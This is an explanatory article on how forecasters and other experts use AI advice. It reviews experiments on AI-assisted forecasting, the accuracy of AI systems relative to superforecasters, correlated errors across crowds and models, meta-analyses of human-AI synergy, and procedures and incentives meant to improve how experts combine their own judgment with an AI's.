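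Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at answering forecasting questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as the risk of a naval clash in the South China Sea. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, one group, the Good Judgment Project, had no statistical models for most of the questions and relied on volunteers from around the world. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters.

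IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition added machine forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE, a system on which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. For 177 of the questions, a simple statistical model made forecasts by extending the past pattern of a series, such as an exchange rate. The researchers randomly assigned some users to see only historical data and others to see the model's forecast as well. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the model's forecasts were more accurate.

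SAGE's combined forecasts also beat a baseline that used no machine forecasts. But the system itself mixed machine forecasts into the final result, so those forecasts could have improved it even when users ignored them.

Users apparently did ignore the machine forecasts much of the time. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, analysed an eight-month tournament on the same platform. Forecasters had not recorded a first estimate, so the researchers inferred what they would have believed from a control group that saw the same charts without the machine forecasts. They estimated that people gave the machine forecasts an average weight of 0.14, well below the average of 0.39 in advice experiments. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.39 comes from individuals and the 0.14 from comparing groups.

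Even this small weight made forecasts more alike. If everyone moves 14% of the way toward the same number, the variance of their forecasts should fall to 74% (0.86²) of its original size. The variance was 0.052 among people who saw the machine forecasts, which is 71% of the 0.073 among those who didn't.

Abeliuk and colleagues found that only the best forecasters gave machine forecasts more weight when they could be expected to be accurate. Few studies of advice have found this kind of selectivity, which makes expertise useful. Forecasters in general tended to follow machine forecasts that fitted their existing beliefs, which looks more like confirmation bias than anchoring.

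### A careful assistant and an overconfident one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave forecasters a language model that they could question and argue with. In the study, 991 members of the public made numerical forecasts on 21 November 2023 for the end of December. They earned $5 each, and three people drawn from the ten most accurate won $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. They told the first to behave like a superforecaster by starting from the base rate (how often similar things had happened before), weighing arguments on both sides and giving a range of uncertainty. They told the second to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker model told not to make forecasts. Participants had to send their chatbot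 at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

The table shows the errors of the two assistants when the researchers simply asked them the questions, and the errors of the three groups of participants. The participants' errors are in units of the control group's spread on each question, after the researchers capped extreme answers.

| Forecast for December 2023 | Careful assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone | Control group's error | Error with careful assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
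|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint server | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
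| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The careful assistant reduced forecasters' average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were further off than the careful assistant's on every question.

This near-tie depends on the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of how much computing the network does. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a vastly smaller number. The median answer in the overconfident assistant's group was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, and therefore much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference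 (p = 0.024). But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to try leaving the question out only after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm the difference.

They also expected weaker forecasters to benefit more, as weaker workers had in several other studies of AI assistance, but found no sign of it. However, they measured skill crudely, with three probability questions and guesses about how other participants would answer. One of the three questions was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world by the end of the year, which was nearly certain. In the control group, people who did well on the skill test were not significantly more accurate on the main questions than people who did badly. Because the test barely identified good forecasters, it can't show whether AI helps them less.

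The effect of question difficulty is just as uncertain. How much each assistant helped did not differ significantly between easy and hard questions. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident assistant helped less on hard questions than on easy ones, but that leaves only one hard question, about migrants.

### Why a biased assistant might help

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder, regardless of how good its forecasts were. That may be true, but the control group's chatbot differed from the others in several ways. It ran on a weaker model, gave no numbers and did not discuss the future. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. Researchers could test the explanation by giving everyone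 the same strong model and letting it state numbers to only half of them.

A simpler explanation is that many participants did not know the right order of magnitude. Someone who would have guessed a million flights a day gains a lot from an estimate that is 46% too high. The results by question partly fit this. The overconfident assistant helped greatly with flights, which few people could estimate. People using it did slightly worse than the control group on the rouble, whose exchange rate anyone could look up. Its forecasts were also too high on all six questions, which may have helped people who would otherwise have guessed too low.

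The experiment therefore shows that a biased assistant can help people who know little about a question, when the alternative is a chatbot that won't give a number. It doesn't show that bias is harmless or that people corrected for it. Participants gave no forecast before consulting the chatbot, so we can't calculate how far its numbers moved them. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the weak one could have made forecasts worse, though Schoenegger and colleagues think that unlikely. An expert who already knows roughly how many flights there are would gain much less from a rough number, and could lose more from a biased one.

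Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of having a person involved might not last. They point to chess, where humans were much stronger than computers before 1994, could still help when paired with them for about the next ten years, and were much weaker after 2004.

### How good AI forecasters are now

In 2023, GPT-4 did no better in a forecasting tournament than someone who answered 50% to every question. AI forecasters are now close to the best humans, and by some measures level with them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench scores AI systems on "dataset" questions, about regularly published figures such as share prices, and "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting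 platforms. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The institute could not reject the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too little data can miss real differences. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would compare on later questions. It says this method becomes less reliable with time, and promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

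Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. It also argues that many of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. Finally, it says that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was given.

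Copying the market price matters less for a ranking than for someone who wants advice. An AI that does this can be very accurate, but it gives a forecaster no new information if she has already seen the price. Good Judgment's own evidence for superforecasters is weaker. Good Judgment reports that before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut in interest rates, while the market probability was in the low 90s and an AI system's forecast was just below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 90% would have had a Brier score of only 0.01, where 0 is perfect, and one event can't show that certainty was justified.

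The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a more recent comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so the result is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They no longer have the large lead over AI on Metaculus that Good Judgment cited in its reply.

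The professionals still did well individually. Four of the ten beat every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, now thinks they are close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

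AI forecasters may be weaker on less familiar kinds of question. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Ministers and companies often care about these questions. AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier, but there is no good measure of how it does now.

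### What the forecaster adds

When AI forecasts were poor, it made sense to ask whether an AI could help a forecaster. An AI that is as accurate as the forecaster will nearly always help her, because she can at least average the two forecasts. It is harder to know whether she improves the AI's forecast.

The Brier score gives a simple answer for a plain average of two probabilities:

average's score = (her score + AI's score) / 2 − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

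This holds for every question, whatever the outcome. If the analyst gives a ceasefire a 30% chance, the AI gives it 60% and it happens, their scores are 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325. Subtracting a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts, 0.0225, gives 0.3025, which is the score of the average forecast, 45%.

Over many questions, the benefit of averaging a forecaster's estimates with an AI's depends on how much the two disagree. Suppose a superforecaster and an AI both have a Brier score of 0.10. If their estimates are typically 20 points apart, the average scores 0.09. If they are typically 5 points apart, it scores 0.0994, so her forecasts add almost nothing to the AI's. A forecaster who reads the AI's estimate before forming her own may end up adding this little even if she is very good.

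If a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 and the AI has a score of 0.08, a plain average of their forecasts beats the AI alone only when the two typically differ by more than 28 percentage points. With the best possible weights, 20 points is enough. A less accurate forecaster can therefore still contribute if she disagrees with the AI often enough and for good reasons. Similarly, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that combining a prediction market's forecasts with those of a slightly less accurate AI system gave better forecasts than the market alone.

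Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters and AI together will produce the best forecasts. This is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim, and no published experiment seems to have compared superforecasters who use an AI with the same AI alone.

The nearest is a small pilot with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 people forecast questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered her own forecasts. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. The models also answered all the questions alone. Ming then sorted the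 people with AI into three groups according to how they had used it. Brier scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
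| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged 13.6, slightly better than people without it but far worse than the AI alone. Most of them would have done better by submitting the AI's forecast unchanged. Only the nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than it as a group, and they came close to the market. These nine were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others, and better at taking other people's perspectives. Scores on reasoning tests did not predict who did well with AI.

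This is weak evidence that the way people use an AI determines whether they add anything. Ming did not assign people to the three styles and identified them only afterwards, so the nine may have been better forecasters to begin with. Their lead over the AI was also not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Some of the other results are odd. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers should have scored about as well as the AI but did not, and those who checked their guesses against it did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

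### When a whole crowd consults similar AIs

Organisations often combine many people's forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel. AI advice can make each person more accurate and the group less so. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate next year's inflation, with a typical error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.2 between any two people's errors. The average squared error of the group's mean is

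(typical error)² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

where r is the correlation and n the number of people. This comes to 0.83, for a typical error of 0.9 points. If everyone consults the same AI, individual errors might shrink to 1.5 points while the correlation rises to 0.6. The group's typical error would then grow to about 1.2 points, although every member had improved.

Schoenegger and colleagues also took the median forecast of each group of participants, as a tournament might, and measured its error. Across all six questions, the median was off by 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the careful assistant and 0.41 with the overconfident one. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. On those five questions, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. The control group's members made large mistakes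 in different directions, while the overconfident assistant's forecasts were always too high. Because the result reverses when the Bitcoin question is included, Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

Consulting models from different companies may not restore much variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 past questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of people in earlier research. If the models are equally accurate, three estimates with that correlation provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

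The correlation probably overstates the problem, though. Two forecasters who correctly give every question a 60% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts miss each outcome by the same amount. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared mistakes. These older models answered from memory. Today's systems search for current news, so they may share fewer errors or different ones.

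Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts just before the launch with those about three months later. The crowd had moved slightly toward the forecasts the models would give (a correlation of 0.20). But it had also moved toward the right answers, as people do when news arrives, and after adjusting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

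That is only partly reassuring, because the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated and could easily have missed a modest influence. Few forecasters would have been relying on ChatGPT in early 2023, and the models that Spiro used to predict ChatGPT's influence came out later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to follow an AI. AI now forecasts as well as professionals, which gives them much more reason to follow it.

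People and AI may also make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd's errors varied across five subjects much as the models' errors did. In technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, though five subjects are too few to establish that. In a more recent example from Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one. Checking the human forecast against the AI forecast would not have revealed the mistake. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year.

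Adding more AIs isn't a reliable remedy either. In the Metaculus summer contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly tied with them. Much of that gap must come from including worse bots, but averaging so many forecasts did not make up for it. An organisation that relies on a crowd of forecasters could record each person's forecast before and after they consult an AI. It could then measure how much the AI had narrowed the range of forecasts, and combine the independent forecasts with the AI's own.

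## Whether expert and AI together beat the better of the two

A hospital that buys an AI for its radiologists can test for two kinds of benefit. Researchers call it augmentation when the radiologists do better with the AI than without it, and synergy when radiologist and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. If the radiologists alone are right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 85% and the two together in 78%, there is augmentation but no synergy. A hospital that knew these figures could make fewer mistakes by using the AI alone, if the law allowed it.

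### Two meta-analyses

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

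Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine experiments that measured accuracy, errors or quality on different scales. Suppose doctors without AI average 70 points on a diagnostic test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.64 means doctors with AI average 76.4, which is better than about 74% of doctors without it. A g of −0.23 means doctors with AI average 2.3 points less than doctors alone or AI alone, whichever scores higher.

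These averages are poor guides to any particular case. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments and not sampling error. Two conditions explained some of it:

| Experiments | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
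| Creating open-ended content, such as text | 0.19 |

The gain for creating content rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between content creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Most work with estimates and diagnoses resembles the decision tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. Using the AI raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% at classifying birds, and from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, the bird classifiers chose the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one of the two had it. The review readers did so in only about 60% of such cases, and would have been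 right in 69% of them if they had always followed the AI.

Ordinary discounting would produce part of the same pattern, even if everyone were equally good at spotting wrong advice. Suppose an auditor always moves 30% of the way toward an AI's estimate, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If her typical error is $5 million and the AI's is $10 million, her final estimate has a typical error of $4.6 million, smaller than either. If her typical error is $10 million and the AI's is $5 million, her final estimate has a typical error of $7.2 million, much worse than the AI's. As AI systems improve, more professions will probably move from the first situation to the second.

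The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers pick the better party after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose in advance. Average accuracy also leaves out some reasons for keeping a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a human check may be worthwhile if it prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall.

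Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). However, only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used for the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20. The uncertainty range around the −0.35 also overlaps with the range around the earlier −0.23, so there is no good evidence that generative AI has made the shortfall larger.

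In the new analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested many features one at a time and experiments that share one feature often share others. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent from a different company's model family checked another 30. The agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but these are small samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind today's.

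### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. They think the result reflects the experiments as much as the people in them. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

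Ten of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where people learned the correct answer after each case. The table gives the estimated synergy with and without this feedback. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
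| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations. Explanations may help people learn, for example, which features of a case tend to mislead the AI, but only if they find out when the AI was wrong. Without feedback, an explanation may just make the AI more persuasive.

The evidence for this is still weak. The 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the results did hold when the researchers adjusted for each of the other features Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's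 October 2026 announcement of the study, calls the earlier verdict overly pessimistic. That may be right, but so far the reanalysis mainly shows that researchers have seldom tested people who had a chance to learn.

Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt. A hospital could let radiologists practise with the AI on old cases with known outcomes, though the practice would take up their time and establishing the outcomes would take work. An analyst who forecasts ceasefires would have to practise on past conflicts, and the AI's record on those might be misleading if its training data included how they ended.

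People can also learn from advice without hearing the right answer. In 2025, Schultze and colleagues reported three experiments in which students estimated distances between capitals or the weights of household objects. In the first experiment, students who had received other people's estimates on earlier questions were off by 47% on average on later ones, before seeing any advice on them, compared with 70% for students who never received advice. Moving toward the advice then reduced their error only to 43%. In all three experiments, at least three quarters of the benefit of good advice came from this learning and the rest from adjusting individual answers. Poor advice did no significant harm.

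The students probably learned the right scale, for instance that their distance estimates were generally too long. An experienced auditor already knows roughly how large bad loans tend to be, so she has less to gain. This kind of learning also helps augmentation more than synergy. If her first estimates improve by becoming more like the AI's, they will also share more of its errors, and combining the two will add less.

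### Making people think first

Several procedures try to change how people use advice from one case to the next. One of them, cognitive forcing, interrupts people so that they think about a case before accepting an answer. In medicine this can be a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a rule that the doctor must first exclude an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. Some workers had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

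| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them follow fewer wrong AI suggestions but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Going by the figures, they were right in about 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. So they seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. Both groups did much worse than the AI alone.

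The workers found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. Across the designs, workers who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Professionals may be more willing to think hard about their own cases, but forcing can also fail when decisions are consequential. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

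Forcing therefore makes most sense when following a wrong suggestion is much worse than rejecting a right one. It takes extra time in every case, including the large majority in which a good AI is right.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations are supposed to help experts follow good reasoning and reject bad reasoning. But the 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect on synergy, which may be partly because they take effort to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

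By this test, an explanation should help an analyst if it rests on facts she can look up, such as recent peace talks. If the explanation is that both armies are exhausted, she would have to do much of the forecasting herself to check whether that justifies a 60% chance of a ceasefire rather than 40%. Reading a long explanation also takes time.

### Giving advice only some of the time

An AI could also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. If a radiologist almost never misses a certain kind of fracture and the AI sometimes does, its opinion on those fractures will mostly waste her time or mislead her. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that experts spend time resolving each contradiction. They designed a system that estimates whether the AI or the expert is more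 likely to be right and whether the expert would accept the advice, and then advises only when the likely improvement is worth the expert's time.

In tests, this selective system added more value than ordinary AI advisors and avoided making decisions worse. But the tests combined real data with simulated human behaviour, so they show only what selective advice could achieve if people behaved as the model assumes. The system also needs records of each expert's past judgments, confidence and responses to advice, which few employers have.

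A newer experiment tested how real people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight financial decisions with AI advice. Half received advice every time. The others learned that the AI would advise only when its input was judged useful, and received none on two of the eight decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

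Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38% switched when advice was constant and 53% when it was selective. Among the rest, 73% and 68% switched, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts may have been more willing to listen to selective advice because they had fewer recommendations to deal with.

The researchers chose at random the cases in which the AI stayed silent, so better advice cannot explain the result. But the groups differed in more than the amount of advice. In cases where the first group got no advice, the AI recommended that the second group choose a different option, even if their first choice was equally good. The second group may have tired of pointless suggestions rather than of advice in general. The "experts" were just the 30% who rated their own skills highest. Accepting a recommendation also did not always improve a decision.

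When an AI withholds its advice, an expert may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong. Even if an organisation withholds the advice only where the AI is weak, it would still be a mistake to leave every other decision to the expert. In an experiment described in an interview published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it. In cases like those, an organisation that cares only about accuracy should let the AI decide.

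### Judging separately and combining afterwards

The other procedures let the expert decide how to use the advice. An organisation can instead collect the expert's judgment and the AI's separately and combine them by a fixed rule. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested such a rule for yes-or-no decisions. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

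They compared this with ordinary AI advice, using the same ten datasets in which people had proved poor at telling good advice from bad. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The difference came from how the two procedures settled disagreements:

| When person and AI disagreed | Ordinary advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | Final answer right in 34% | Final answer right in 71% |
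| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | Final answer right in 80% | Final answer right in 47% |

Keeping their own answers helped people when the AI was wrong but hurt them more when it was right. A second person had no earlier answer to defend. The rule worked without anyone having to recognise bad advice.

Whether it achieves synergy depends on how good the people and the AI are. The rule gives the right answer whenever at least two of the three are right. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy is

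p² + 2p(1 − p)a

A majority vote of two people and an AI is more accurate than one person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. But if the AI is accurate enough, the vote does worse than the AI alone, because two mistaken people can outvote it.

| Accuracy of each person | The rule beats both person and AI if the AI's accuracy is |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 70% | 50% to 84% |
| 80% | 50% to 94% |
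| 90% | 50% to 99% |

If their errors are independent, two radiologists who are each right 80% of the time can join an AI that is right 90% of the time in a majority vote and raise accuracy to about 93%. Two who are each right 70% of the time would lower it to about 87%. In practice the range is probably narrower, since people and AI often find the same cases hard.

The rule's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. Some of the gain over ordinary advice may come simply from asking another person. The researchers also tested the rule by combining answers that people had already given without AI, so nobody worked under it. A doctor who knew she was settling a disagreement might decide differently.

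The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding one AI to a group of diagnosticians substantially improved their joint answer, because people and AI made different mistakes. Groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses. The study used written case descriptions rather than real patients. For numerical estimates, an audit firm could record the auditor's figure and the AI's separately, then average them with weights based on each one's past errors.

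However, a fixed rule can't use details specific to the case. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30%, and the AI's estimate is 60% because it assumes that talks took place. If she never sees that reasoning, she can't discover that the talks never happened, or learn about them if they did and she had missed them.

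## Stakes, incentives and accountability

Most people in advice experiments have little to lose. Yaniv's students earned about 30 US cents for each good estimate of a historical date, whereas a doctor who misjudges a patient's risk can cause a death and end her own career. Having more at stake should lead professionals to use an AI's estimates more carefully than students do only if they gain or lose by the accuracy of each estimate, if that makes them try harder, and if trying harder improves how they use the AI.

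"High stakes" can also mean several different things, and an experiment on one of them may reveal little about the others.

| What is at stake | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | An auditor earns a bonus if her estimate is close to the true loss | How much effort she makes |
| Gravity of the outcome | A missed tumour can kill a patient | How much effort she makes, and whether she consults an AI or a person |
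| Price of the advice | A firm pays a large fee for each AI estimate | How much weight she gives the estimate |
| Accountability | She has to justify her estimate to a committee | How much effort she makes, and which reasons she looks for |

Stakes, incentives and accountability often don't occur together. For example, a radiologist's reading may decide whether a patient lives, but she usually earns the same whether she is right or wrong, and she may never have to explain her reading to anyone.

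### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether large payments reduce four well-known errors of judgment, including anchoring, among 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind with a bonus for correctly answering the one a computer picked. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions and about $130 in others. The larger sum was 108% of the median student's monthly income.

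In the anchoring task, each student calculated a number from her phone number and year of birth. The number was about 20 for some students and about 80 for others, and obviously had nothing to do with the questions. She might then have to say whether light takes more or less than that number of minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimate the time. To win the bonus, her estimate had to be within two minutes of the correct answer.

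Students with the larger bonus spent 24% longer on these questions, but the irrelevant number influenced them about as much. With either bonus, students who had drawn a number near 80 gave estimates about 30 points higher than those who had drawn one near 20. The anchoring index was 0.49 with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. Enke and colleagues could rule out a fall in the index of more than about 0.17, but not a smaller one.

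The larger bonus led students to spend 39% more time across all the tasks. The table shows what they gained from it on the questions with a single right answer.

| Task | Time per question, small and large bonus | Right answers, small and large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 157 and 213 seconds | 38% and 48% |
| Working out a risk from a test result, given percentages | 303 and 445 seconds | 11% and 8% |
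| The same, given counts and a diagram | 369 and 560 seconds | 25% and 33% |
| Choosing how to test an abstract rule | 175 and 227 seconds | 19% and 14% |
| Choosing how to test a familiar rule | 106 and 135 seconds | 59% and 62% |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people want to answer that the ball costs 10 shillings. A little extra effort to check this exposes the mistake, because the bat would then cost 110 shillings and the pair 120.

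The other tasks offer no such check. A student who rereads the question about Jupiter can't see how much the number 80 has raised her estimate. The questions about test results are harder still, and closer to what a doctor does with an AI's warning. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of cancer, because the healthy women who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones. When the bonus was large, students who didn't know how to combine these figures spent over two minutes longer on the problem but did no better.

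The result would have surprised many economists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students trained in experimental economics to predict it. On average, they expected performance to rise by about a quarter from no bonus to the small one, and by another quarter from the small bonus to the large one.

The students had one session and could not ask anyone for help, so the experiment could not show whether large rewards would, over a career, lead a professional to take a statistics course or hire someone who has. But the available evidence on professionals is no more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference.

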